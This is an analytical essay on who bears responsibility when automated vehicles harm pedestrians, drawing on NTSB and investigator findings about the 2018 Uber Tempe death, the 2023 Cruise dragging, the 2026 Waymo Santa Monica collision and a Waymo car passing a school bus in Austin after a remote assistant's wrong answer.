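Until the autumn of 2017, each Uber test car carried two employees, one to watch the road and another to record how the system behaved. Uber then removed the second employee and gave both jobs to the driver, who recorded events on a tablet. This allowed Uber to run more cars. Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) reports that some staff believed the aim was to spread labour costs over more miles, which Uber denies. Two drivers whom Uber had fired for using their phones told the magazine that they would not have done so with a colleague in the car.

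Both decisions left the driver with more to do and less backup. The NTSB concluded that each had removed a layer of protection. Either decision would have mattered less without the other, since a second person might have seen Herzberg, and Volvo's brakes might have stopped the car even if nobody saw her.

### A driver with almost nothing to do

A camera inside the car recorded Vasquez looking down towards the centre console 6 seconds before the crash and looking up about 1 second before it. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. During the trip, she looked down towards the console for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time.

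Vasquez's personal phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and the NTSB concluded that the phone had distracted her. Her lawyers, according to Newsday (2023), said the show was playing on the passenger seat while she looked at a messaging program for Uber employees on her work phone. On either account she wasn't watching the road, but if the work program distracted her, some of the responsibility would shift to Uber. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury decided which account was right.

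Uber had no formal safety plan at the time, but its procedures implied a safety argument: the software was still in development and would make mistakes, and the driver would notice them and take over. Uber's written rules told drivers to keep their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake pedal. The argument depended on drivers doing this for hours while the car drove itself. Vasquez had completed the same 11-mile loop 73 times, and on the night of the crash the car prompted her to take over once in 39 minutes.

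The NTSB cites research in which people were worse at spotting an automatic system's failures when those failures were rare, an effect known as automation complacency. Carmakers and technology companies had already seen this effect on the road. According to Wired, Google let employees test its self-driving cars on their commutes in 2013 and told them to stay ready to take over. The employees typed on their phones, curled their eyelashes and slept. Google ended the experiment within weeks and decided to aim for cars that needed no human driver.

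Suppose the software mishandles one pedestrian in 1,000, and an attentive driver misses one in 100 of those mistakes. Together they fail once in 100,000 encounters. But if the driver looks down a third of the time and misses every mistake that happens then, they fail about once in 3,000. Now suppose Uber halves the number of software mistakes, and the driver, with less to do, looks down two-thirds of the time. They still fail about once in 3,000. An engineer who multiplied the software's new error rate by the driver's old miss rate would wrongly conclude that the test had become twice as safe.

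Uber had evidence that the assumption about drivers was false. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 drivers breaking its ban on phones, and it retrained nine and fired nine. It probably missed others, because managers seldom checked the video unless somebody had reported a problem. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's video.

### What investigators and prosecutors decided

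The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the probable cause of the crash was the failure of the safety driver, Vasquez, to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also found that Uber had contributed through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its drivers, and a lack of measures to counter their complacency about the automation. It attributed all three failures to Uber's inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were the decision of the pedestrian, Herzberg, to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

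This ranking is open to question. NTSB itself describes long periods of distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, which Uber had failed to guard against. If the job predictably led to distraction, Uber's design of the job was an earlier cause. NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote separately that the sequence of events was "predictable except for the exact time and place", but he also held Vasquez and Herzberg partly responsible for their own choices.

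Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter ten days after the crash, and with her parents and son some months later. The Maricopa County prosecutor had worked with Uber before, so he passed the criminal case to neighbouring Yavapai County. Its attorney, Sheila Polk, announced in a letter that she had found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" (Polk, 2019). She gave no reasons in the letter and returned the case to Maricopa County for further review.

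In 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which carried up to eight years in prison (newmobility.news, *Driver convicted for deadly accident in Uber’s self-driving car*, 2023). Road safety campaigners objected that the charge left out her employer, the carmaker and whoever had designed the road (Streetsblog, *Human Driver of ‘Driverless’ Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death*, 2020). In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because it had sent her out without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only", to watch the road.

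### Four senses of responsibility

The lawyer and the prosecutor could both be right, because "responsible" has several meanings. Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *What's my role?*, use four senses that go back to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart:

- **Role responsibility** covers the duties of a position, such as Vasquez's duty to watch the road and take over in an emergency.
- **Causal responsibility** means having contributed to what happened. Vasquez, Uber, Herzberg and the driving system all did.
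- **Legal responsibility** is liability to punishment, a court order or a payment of compensation. Vasquez's conviction is an example.
- **Moral responsibility** concerns whether someone deserves praise or blame. Ryan and colleagues separate being held to account by other people from having acted voluntarily.

An actor can be responsible in one sense but not in another. The driving system had a role and helped to cause the death, but nobody can sensibly punish or blame it. An employer may have to pay for harm caused by an employee even if the employer's own conduct did not contribute to the harm. The prosecutor was talking about Vasquez's role, while her lawyer was talking about causes and blame.

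### Modelling who had which duty

Ryan and colleagues turn these distinctions into a method that engineers can use during development or after an accident. The basic statement is "Actor(A) is responsible for Occurrence(O)". The actor can be a person, an organisation or an AI system, and the occurrence is a decision, an action or an omission. The method works as follows:

1. List the actors, first those who operate the system and then those who develop it.
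2. List their duties, and the things they produce or rely on, such as a collision warning.
3. Draw the links between them, including who uses whose output and who has authority over whom.
4. Go through each duty with a set of guidewords: insufficient, misassigned, overloaded, duplicated, missing, late and incorrect.
5. After an accident, add the causal, legal and moral links.

In the Tempe model, Ryan and colleagues mark the first four duties below as late or insufficient. The last four rows list other NTSB findings that fit the same guidewords.

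| Duty | Who had it | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Warn of a collision | Driving system | Late |
| Watch for collisions and take over | Vasquez | Insufficient and late |
| Analyse the risks of the test system | Uber | Insufficient |
| Maintain a good safety culture | Uber | Insufficient |
| Check that drivers pay attention | Uber | Insufficient |
| Record events while watching the road | Vasquez | Overloaded |
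| Act as safety manager | Head of operations, who had no safety management experience | Misassigned |
| Review the plan for testing | Arizona | Missing |

Uber's weak risk analysis left the system unprepared for people crossing away from a crosswalk, which contributed to the late warning and left the driver no time to respond. Ryan and colleagues conclude that the other actors' shortcomings arguably increased the burden of risk on the driver. Uber had also used motorised dummies on a test track to train drivers to expect jaywalkers, so it evidently knew about this hazard and relied on its drivers to handle it.

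At any given moment, Vasquez had what she needed to do her job, since the street was lit, her view was clear and the brake pedal worked. But she lacked help with staying attentive for hours. She had no colleague beside her, no device to detect when she looked away, and no warning from the car when it first detected something it could not identify. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. These changes show that help was available, but the lack of it doesn't excuse streaming a television show while supervising a car.

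The model treats Uber as a single actor because public documents do not identify who made each decision, so it can't separate an overworked engineer from the executive who set the deadline. Ryan and colleagues consider Uber morally responsible for its safety culture, but suggest that pressure to deliver may have made its poor risk analysis involuntary. This defence is reasonable for an individual engineer but much less convincing for the company, because its own leaders created much of the pressure. Former employees told Wired that managers urged drivers to "crush miles".

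The model also leaves out people who shaped the situation without having a task in the test. The city of Tempe had laid brick paths across the central reservation and put up signs telling people not to cross there. Herzberg's daughter told Wired that she and her mother had often crossed there. After the crash, the city replaced the paths with rocks.

### A responsibility gap, or blame in the wrong place

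Some philosophers argue that accidents like this may leave nobody to blame. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) explains that Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" for this problem in 2004. Manufacturers normally answer for defects in their products. But if a machine acts in ways its maker could neither foresee nor control, it seems unfair to hold the maker responsible, and the machine can't be responsible itself. Society then has to either ban such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

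Uber could not have foreseen the exact sequence of classifications in the table. But Matthias's argument doesn't fit the rest of the crash well, because engineers had chosen the features that made the sequence dangerous. They had designed the system to discard an object's history when its classification changed, to delay braking, and not to account for jaywalking. Uber's cars had covered the route about 50,000 times, and drivers routinely saw people crossing in the middle of the road.

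*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2020) divides the problem into three gaps. A semantic gap arises when nobody can fully specify what a system should do. A responsibility gap arises when the normal conditions for holding people morally responsible are absent, and a liability gap when the normal conditions for compensating victims are absent. It is debatable whether the Tempe crash involved each of these. Uber's software lacked a rule for jaywalkers, but Uber added one within months, so this part of the specification could be written. Herzberg's family received money through settlements, but as a result no court decided whether Uber was liable. Ryan and colleagues call this a missed opportunity.

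*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) describes another way to divide the problem, from the philosophers Santoni de Sio and Mecacci. As well as gaps in blame and explanation, they identify a gap in active responsibility, where nobody is in a position to prevent the harm. This last gap fits the Uber case better, because the company had no safety division and no manager whose main job was to assess the risk of testing on public roads.

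The researcher Madeleine Elish worries about the opposite problem, that people will blame the wrong person rather than nobody. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, the person nearest the machine can become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, absorbing the blame for a failure of the whole system although they had little control over it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to Tempe and to Air France flight 447, whose pilots took most of the blame for its crash. Their autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way that its certification process recognised, which left only the pilots to blame. A similar question arose in 2026 about a remote worker, after a driverless car passed a school bus in Austin.

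Elish's account explains well why the criminal case ended with one defendant. Vasquez was on video and her duty was easy to state, while Uber's failings were spread across many meetings and employees. But she differs from the typical victim of a moral crumple zone, because she could probably have prevented the crash by doing what Uber had trained her to do. Her punishment may have been justified, but it may also have left most of the responsibility for the crash unaddressed.

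*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes a psychological model that links blame for unintended harm to a person's obligation and capacity to prevent it. This model supports blaming both Vasquez, who had that obligation and capacity for the last few seconds, and Uber, which had far more capacity and had it for months. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) reports that other studies have found people blame a human driver even when automation limits the driver's ability to intervene. The public's tendency to blame the driver is therefore weak evidence that Vasquez deserved most of the blame.

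### Assigning responsibility in advance

Some reply that responsibility gaps are avoidable because people can decide before an accident who will answer for what. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues more simply that someone always chooses to switch the machine on, and that this choice is enough to make them responsible. In Tempe, Vasquez pulled up a red knob and pressed a silver button to start the driving system, but Uber's managers chose the car, the software, the route and the staffing. The argument must cover the managers' choices as well, or it will assign responsibility to whoever has the least say.

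Contracts and company rules are a more practical way to assign duties, and Uber had already used them. Its procedures made the driver responsible for avoiding collisions, and it banned phones and could dismiss drivers for using them. Vasquez's duty was clear before the trip began, and the prosecutor relied on it at her sentencing. Uber's own duties were much vaguer. Assigning responsibility in advance did not prevent the crash, and it made the person with the least power to change how the test worked easier to blame.

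Arizona law required drivers to take care to avoid pedestrians and banned them from watching video, but it did not require Uber to submit a test plan or get approval for one. An order the governor signed 17 days before the crash required companies testing cars with nobody inside to send the state a short written statement about safety. Uber didn't need to send one because its cars had drivers. The state, like Uber, treated having a person in the driver's seat as a safeguard without asking for evidence that this worked.

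Role design is the most promising of these approaches, provided each duty comes with the means to carry it out. Someone who has to watch the road needs short shifts, a colleague and a prompt when their attention wanders. Someone else needs to check that these measures work and have the power to stop the test if they don't. The political theorist Dennis Thompson recommends giving conflicting responsibilities to different people or bodies. Uber did the opposite by making its head of operations the safety manager as well.

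Ryan and colleagues want this analysis to form part of the safety case, and some researchers would also add an explicit argument about ethics. They point out that a record of who did what can protect careful engineers from unfair blame. It could also protect a company that wrote "the driver will intervene" and filed that as proof of diligence. An assessor would have to ask for evidence on whether people can perform each duty, such as how often drivers look away after two hours and how many staged hazards they miss.

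Ryan and colleagues built their Tempe model after the NTSB had explained the crash, so it is hard to know whether such an analysis would have saved Herzberg. However, Robbie Miller, an operations manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, had reached similar conclusions before the crash. Five days before it, he emailed executives and lawyers to complain that some drivers seemed poorly trained and that cars were being damaged almost every other day. He urged them to put a second person back in each car and to run far fewer cars.

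## Pedestrians struck by driverless cars in 2023 and 2026

Uber's test car in Tempe had a human driver to correct its mistakes. By 2023, Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, were running taxis in San Francisco with no driver. Such a car has to choose its own speed around pedestrians and decide whether to stay put or move after a collision. In October 2023, a Cruise car moved after a collision when it should have stayed put, and dragged a woman along the street. The choice of speed is central to a federal inquiry into a Waymo car that hit a child in January 2026.

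### San Francisco, 2 October 2023

At 9:29 pm an empty Cruise robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a woman walked into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane but stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the robotaxi, which ran over her, stopped, and then drove on for 20 feet (6 m) with her underneath. The Nissan's driver fled, and the woman survived with severe injuries.

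The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for Cruise and General Motors, and its report includes a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. From the report's scattered timelines, Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, assembled a single sequence:

| Seconds before or after the robotaxi hit her | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| 7.9 before | She enters the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
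| 5.3 before | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 mph |
| 2.9 before | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| 0.78 before | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet (6.6 m) ahead | 18.4 mph |
| 0.25 before | The robotaxi starts to steer and brake | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 after | It stops | 0 |
| 1.83 after | It starts to pull over, dragging her | Up to 7.7 mph |
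| 8.8 after | It stops for good | 0 |

Exponent concluded that the robotaxi might not have been able to avoid hitting the pedestrian. Koopman, citing a more detailed part of the same analysis, writes that it would have missed her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. The recorded figures narrowly support Koopman. Braking at 0.9 g from 18.4 mph takes about 3.8 m, which would have left 2.7 m, or a third of a second, to react, and that might be enough for a computer but not for a person.

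A few seconds earlier, the robotaxi had more than doubled its speed while the woman was in its lane, because its software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. The prediction was correct, but California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, partly because people turn back or fall. By a rough calculation, if the robotaxi had held its speed at 13.5 mph once she left its lane, it would have been about 6 m further back when she landed, nearly doubling the gap. Moderate braking would then have been enough to avoid hitting her, even with the same half-second delay. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, also found two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

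The software had tracked both the woman and the Nissan, and their predicted paths crossed. But it did not account for the possibility that two other road users might collide, so it did not predict that she could end up back in its lane. Cruise staff later called the scenario an "insane hypothetical". It was unusual, but collisions in the next lane are ordinary enough that a city taxi should at least slow down for one.

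### The rule that made pulling over count as safe

According to its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over out of traffic after many collisions and to stay where they were after others. The choice depended on what the car had hit, how severe the collision seemed, and whether the impact was at the front or the side.

Pulling over after a crash can make people safer, because a car standing in a traffic lane may cause another crash or block an ambulance, and moving it to the edge of the road takes only a few seconds. But it is safer only if nobody is in front of the car or underneath it. Cruise's rule for side impacts assumed that the software could tell them from frontal ones, and that a person hit from the side would be clear of the wheels.

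The first assumption failed in San Francisco. The software estimated the location of the impact from where it had tracked objects just beforehand. By then the woman was so close that the car's body hid most of her from the lidar, which could detect only her raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and made it pull over instead of making an emergency stop. The second assumption is also doubtful, because someone hit by the side of a car can fall under its rear wheels.

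A map error also contributed. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, where the rule called for it to stop, but the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the car drove on to find a better place to stop. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash.

Exponent ruled out the car's failure to recognise a pedestrian as a cause of the dragging. When choosing what to do after a collision, the software treated anything that wasn't a vehicle as a pedestrian. The rule therefore allowed the car to drive off after hitting what might be a person, based on an estimate of that person's position made when the sensors could barely detect them.

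The car had other evidence that something was wrong. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, and a front wheel spun because her body was resisting the car's movement. The software did not connect either of these with a trapped person. It eventually stopped the car because it treated the difference in wheel speeds as a fault. Otherwise, according to Koopman, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet. As with a walking robot that has to sit down near people, moving to the supposedly safe state was itself dangerous.

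Waiting a few seconds would probably have prevented the dragging. Cruise's remote assistants, who gave the cars guidance but did not drive them, connected within five seconds and could see and hear the bumps. But the robotaxi waited only a twentieth of a second after stopping before it started to pull over. Koopman (2024, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*) suggests Cruise may have wanted its cars to get out of the way quickly because San Francisco had complained for months about robotaxis blocking the road. The investigators' published report does not confirm this. If that was the reason, it was a poor one for this kind of collision, because a car that has run someone over has to wait for the police and an ambulance anyway.

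Cruise recalled the software on all 950 of its driverless systems and wrote an update that would have kept the car still. It estimated that a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven just over five million miles before this crash, the first in which one of them injured a pedestrian. Even at a rate of one per 10 million miles, there was about a 60% chance that five million miles would pass without such a collision, so a clean record was weak evidence that the rule was safe. But at that same rate, a fleet of 950 cars each driving 100 miles a day would have one such collision every three and a half months on average.

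Regulators could not examine the rule until they knew what it had caused. The morning after the crash, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. Cruise planned to brief officials by playing a video and letting it "speak for itself", but bad internet connections may have kept several of them from seeing all of it. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise had meant to mislead officials, but called its approach fundamentally flawed. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October.

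### Santa Monica, 23 January 2026

Just over two years later, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, at about 8:30 on a Friday morning. The car had dropped off a passenger in front of the school and was driving away empty. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reconstructs what happened from the car's cameras and a school surveillance camera. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and hurried across the road between it and the Chevrolet Suburban ahead, which hid her from the approaching Waymo.

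The Waymo car braked from 17 mph and hit her near its front-right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb. Police said first responders examined her and reported no injuries, according to Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), but the NTSB records that she reported minor injuries and didn't need an ambulance.

This time the car stayed in its lane after the collision. A remote assistant in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. Koopman had recommended something close to this after the Cruise crash, although this case was much easier because the girl had got up and walked away.

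The speed limit where the car hit her was 25 mph, so 17 mph was well within the law. But a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet (12 m) earlier, and the car had left it less than two seconds before the collision. The children, the crossing guard and the waiting cars were a better guide to the danger than where the school zone ended.

On 28 January, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the car showed appropriate caution so close to a school at drop-off time, whether it kept to posted speed limits, and what it did after the impact. The document that opened the inquiry, *ODI Resume* (2026), describes the SUV as double-parked, whereas the NTSB's later account has it waiting in a queue. The difference could affect the inquiry, because a double-parked car outside a school strongly suggests that a child is about to get out, while a car can't slow to a crawl for every queue at a stop sign.

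Police said the girl had crossed away from the crosswalk and the crossing guard on duty, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*. That may matter for legal fault, but a safety case for a car that drives past schools can't assume that nine-year-olds will use the crosswalk.

The account the NTSB published on 3 March was preliminary, and the agency had not yet determined a cause. Both federal inquiries appeared to be still open in early December 2026. In October, NHTSA also began to assess a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones, according to another NHTSA *ODI Resume* (2026).

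### Waymo's comparison with an attentive driver

Five days after the collision, Waymo argued that its car had done better than a human driver would have. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it touched the girl. According to the company's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Impact energy rises with the square of speed, so the modelled driver would have hit her with more than five times the energy.

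Waymo's post gives no braking rates, but if the car and the modelled driver both brake at 0.8 g from 17 mph, the difference between 6 and 14 mph means the driver starts braking about 0.27 seconds after the car. That is a believable advantage for a computer that monitors every direction and doesn't have to move a foot between pedals. An attentive driver is also a demanding standard, since many real drivers are tired or looking at a phone. The comparison is good evidence in Waymo's favour on the narrow question of how quickly the car braked once the girl appeared.

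It is much weaker evidence about the seconds before she appeared. Waymo's comparison puts the human driver in the "same situation", which presumably means approaching at the same 17 mph. We can use the same braking rate to estimate what would have happened at lower speeds, if the car had started to brake at the same point on the road and the person 0.27 seconds later:

| Who is driving | Speed on approach | Speed on impact | Source |
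|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's car | 17 mph | Under 6 mph | Waymo's account |
| Attentive person | 17 mph | 14 mph | Waymo's model |
| Waymo's car | 15 mph | Stops just short | Calculated here from Waymo's figures |
| Attentive person | 12 mph | About 2 mph | Calculated here from Waymo's figures |

If Waymo's car had been going 2 mph slower, it could have stopped in time. An ordinary attentive driver who had slowed to 12 mph because of the school would have hit the girl more gently than Waymo's car did, despite reacting later. These estimates are rough because they use rounded speeds. A slower car would also have reached her later, which might have given her time to get clear. She was crossing from the car's left, and the right headlight that hit her was almost the last part of the car's front she had to pass.

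It is unclear whether a careful person would have driven more slowly. Parents who know the street might drive slowly past the queue, or they might drive at 25 mph because the sign allows it. Investigators could measure how fast other drivers pass the school at drop-off time. Until then, Waymo can fairly say that its car reacted faster than a good driver, but not that it drove more carefully than one.

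In its analysis of the Cruise crash, Exponent concluded that reasonable human drivers would probably not have avoided the woman after the Nissan hit her. That is likely true of a driver doing 18 mph, but a driver who had slowed for her in the crosswalk would have had longer to react. Koopman objects that the analysis applies inconsistent standards, treating the car as a highly capable robot when it accelerates towards a pedestrian but comparing it with a human when it fails to stop.

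Waymo's NIEON model represents an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the danger. Waymo's (2022) response-time framework applies when a crash is already imminent, so it can't assess the driving that led up to that point. In June 2026 the company introduced a successor to NIEON, ReD (Reference Driver). Waymo (2026) says ReD can model how a competent driver anticipates a risk and avoids getting into a conflict, which is needed to assess the Santa Monica case.

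ReD simulates a driver who keeps predicting where other road users might go. The driver follows a plan as long as events fit it. When they don't, the model adds up the mismatch over time, and once the total passes a threshold, the driver makes a new plan to brake, swerve or do both. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) compares the model with human data in three situations: a car ahead that brakes suddenly, an oncoming car that crosses into the driver's lane, and a car that pulls out at a junction. The model was tuned by hand on the first two and tested on the third with the same settings, which is a fair test of whether it works in new situations.

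However, all three situations involved another vehicle, not a pedestrian. The simulated driver also expects others to follow the rules of the road until there is evidence that they won't, which is sensible for an oncoming car but less so for children outside a school. And it tries to maintain a desired speed, which the analyst has to choose based on what seems normal for that street. The model gives weight to safety margins, so the driver might slow down near the queue, but the result would depend partly on the chosen speed. Four of the seven researchers work at Waymo, which uses the model to assess its own cars. The company has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outsiders can at least check how much the result changes with the chosen speed.

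### Pedestrians who learn that the car will stop

Comparisons like Waymo's take the pedestrian's behaviour as given and assess only how the driver responds. This is reasonable over a few seconds, but people also learn from how cars treat them, so a safety case based on how pedestrians behaved last year may not match how they behave next year.

The transport researcher Adam Millard-Ball argues in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) that an encounter between a pedestrian and a car at a crosswalk is similar to the game of chicken, in which two people drive at each other and the one who swerves loses. The table below illustrates this with invented numbers. Going first is worth 1 point to either side, and a collision takes 1,000 points from the pedestrian and 100 from the car's occupants. The pedestrian's score comes first in each cell.

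| | Car gives way | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian crosses** | 1, 0 | −1,000, −100 |
| **Pedestrian waits** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

Two outcomes are stable, meaning neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. Either the pedestrian crosses and the car gives way, or the pedestrian waits and the car keeps going. Which one happens depends on what each predicts the other will do.

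With these scores, crossing is worthwhile if the chance that the car fails to stop is below about 1 in 1,000. Suppose that one human driver in 200 is too drunk or distracted to stop. Crossing then scores an average of −4, so pedestrians wait even when they have the right of way. If a driverless car fails to stop only once in 10,000 times, crossing scores +0.9, and pedestrians who know this will cross. The car can't deter them by appearing not to slow down, because everyone knows its makers have programmed it to stop.

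This could undermine a safety record even if the cars never change. Suppose people step out in front of a company's cars 1,000 times per million miles, and one time in 10,000 ends in a collision. That is one collision every 10 million miles. Now suppose pedestrians grow used to the cars, step out five times as often and leave smaller gaps, so that one time in 2,000 ends in a collision. The company would then have one collision every 400,000 miles, or 25 times as many. Crossing would still be worthwhile for each pedestrian, so their caution would not bring the collision rate down.

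The real effect could be smaller or even the opposite. Millard-Ball expects cars that keep giving way to travel more slowly in dense city centres, and slower cars do less harm when they hit someone. His argument also requires the car to have enough room to brake. The Santa Monica car was braking and still hit the girl, so people who assume that a driverless car will always stop could be badly mistaken near a parked van or a blind corner. The Drive also reports Millard-Ball's caveat that, while human drivers share the road, pedestrians may not be able to tell which cars are driverless and may therefore keep waiting.

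The argument is a prediction from a model. UC Santa Cruz, where he worked, quotes him saying that he wanted to step in front of a driverless car but always saw them "a bit too late". The two collisions don't test the prediction either, because the woman in San Francisco walked out in front of a human driver as well as a robotaxi, and there is no sign that the girl in Santa Monica knew what kind of car was coming.

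A useful field test would film the same crosswalks for a year or more and compare the gaps people accept when crossing in front of driverless and ordinary cars. A week of filming would miss the effect if people need months to learn what the driverless cars do. A simulator could vary the gaps without endangering anyone, but volunteers may take more risks because they know the car can't hurt them.

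Cities and companies may respond to bolder pedestrians in ways that change the risk again. Millard-Ball mentions fences between the pavement and the road, which would restore the kind of barrier that factories have been removing around their robots. A company whose taxis kept getting stuck might instead program them to give way less readily. Pedestrians who had learned to trust the old software could not tell that an update had changed it.

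## A remote assistant's wrong answer at an Austin school bus

On 12 January 2026, eleven days before the collision in Santa Monica, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, drove past a school bus that was picking up children. There was no crash. The car had stopped for the bus and then sent a remote assistant a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. When the assistant wrongly answered no, the car moved off.

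### Six vehicles on East Oltorf Street

The best account so far is the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 am, in clear daylight, the bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop for these signals and stay stopped.

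The Waymo car, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed the bus, this time in the lane to the Waymo car's right. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past while the stop arms were still out. A car behind it followed.

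Until the remote assistant answered, the Waymo car had behaved better than the other five vehicles that passed the bus. The NTSB gives the order of events but no reason for the car's question to the assistant. In *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, Shepardson (2026) reports for Reuters that the passing cars prompted it. That is plausible because software that predicts traffic partly from what surrounding drivers do could assign a lower probability to the possibility that a bus is loading when other drivers ignore it.

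### What remote assistants control

Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). About half work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. They don't watch the cars continuously. When a car's software encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a request to an assistant certified for that kind of question, who usually answers within seconds and then takes a request from another car.

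According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the assistant can watch and rewind live video from the car's outside cameras and see a 3D picture of what the software has detected. Some questions are simple, such as which lane a row of traffic cones closes. In harder cases the assistant can tell the car to use a particular lane or propose a path for it.

The assistant can't steer or brake. Waymo does have a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but the company wrote in a February 2026 letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) that it had never used the tool outside training. Tesla wrote in its letter to the senator that its operators may, as a last resort, drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph.

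Waymo emphasises that its software stays in control. The software keeps making decisions while it waits for an assistant's answer, usually resolves the question before anyone responds, and can reject the advice. In one of the company's examples, a car delayed following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it. Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that the assistants are nevertheless drivers "in a very real sense". In Austin, the assistant's answer seems to have determined whether the car moved, even though the assistant did not operate it.

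The cyclist example also differs from the Austin case in what the software can check. Software can check a proposed path against what its sensors detect, and reject the path if someone is in the way. It is much harder for software to check a person's answer to a factual question that it couldn't settle with confidence itself. If it can't determine whether a bus's lights are flashing, it has little basis for overruling a person who says they aren't.

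*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, concludes that the Austin case casts doubt on the industry's assurance that cars will ignore dangerous advice. The criticism is fair, although Waymo had written only that its software can reject advice, not that it always recognises bad advice. The senator's staff also ask whether a slow connection or the lack of a US driving licence contributed. Neither is likely. Waymo's typical delay to its American centres is 0.15 seconds, and a picture that old would still have shown the stop arms. The concern about licences mainly applies to assistants overseas, and this one was in Michigan.

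### Where the car's safety argument stops

Suppose an engineer writes a safety case for the car alone, claiming that it stops for a loading school bus and stays stopped until the signals end. The evidence might include tests of how well the software detects buses and how quickly the brakes work. The car in Austin could have passed all these tests, since it detected something it should stop for and stopped. The claim failed because the remote assistant, who was outside the system boundary, gave the car a wrong answer.

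To support the claim, the engineer would also need evidence about what the assistant can see, how the software words the question, how often the assistant is wrong about buses, and what the car does with a wrong answer. If the engineer instead assumed that "remote assistants answer correctly", that assumption would be no better supported than "visitors keep their distance" on a factory floor.

Two months before the incident, Waymo (2025) announced that the testing company TÜV SÜD had audited both its safety case programme and its remote assistance programme. The auditors examined how Waymo writes claims and gathers evidence for its safety case. They also reviewed the training of remote assistants and spent several days watching them work. The audits are good evidence that Waymo has orderly procedures. But the auditors judged the two programmes against separate guidelines, and in its announcement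 Waymo mentioned no test of how often a car and an assistant reach the right decision together.

Waymo probably has much of the data for such a test. It logs every interaction, measures how often assistants are correct and how long they take, and makes them pass a test for each type of request. However, it told Markey that the frequency of requests was confidential, and the other six companies he asked also declined to disclose theirs.

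### Why an accurate assistant can be a weak safeguard

An assistant's average accuracy can be misleading because most questions may be much easier than the ones that matter for safety. In this invented example, assistants answer 1,000 requests:

| Question | Requests | Wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a passenger left litter in the car? | 980 | 5 | 99.5% |
| Is this a school bus with active signals? | 20 | 5 | 75% |
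| **All requests** | **1,000** | **10** | **99%** |

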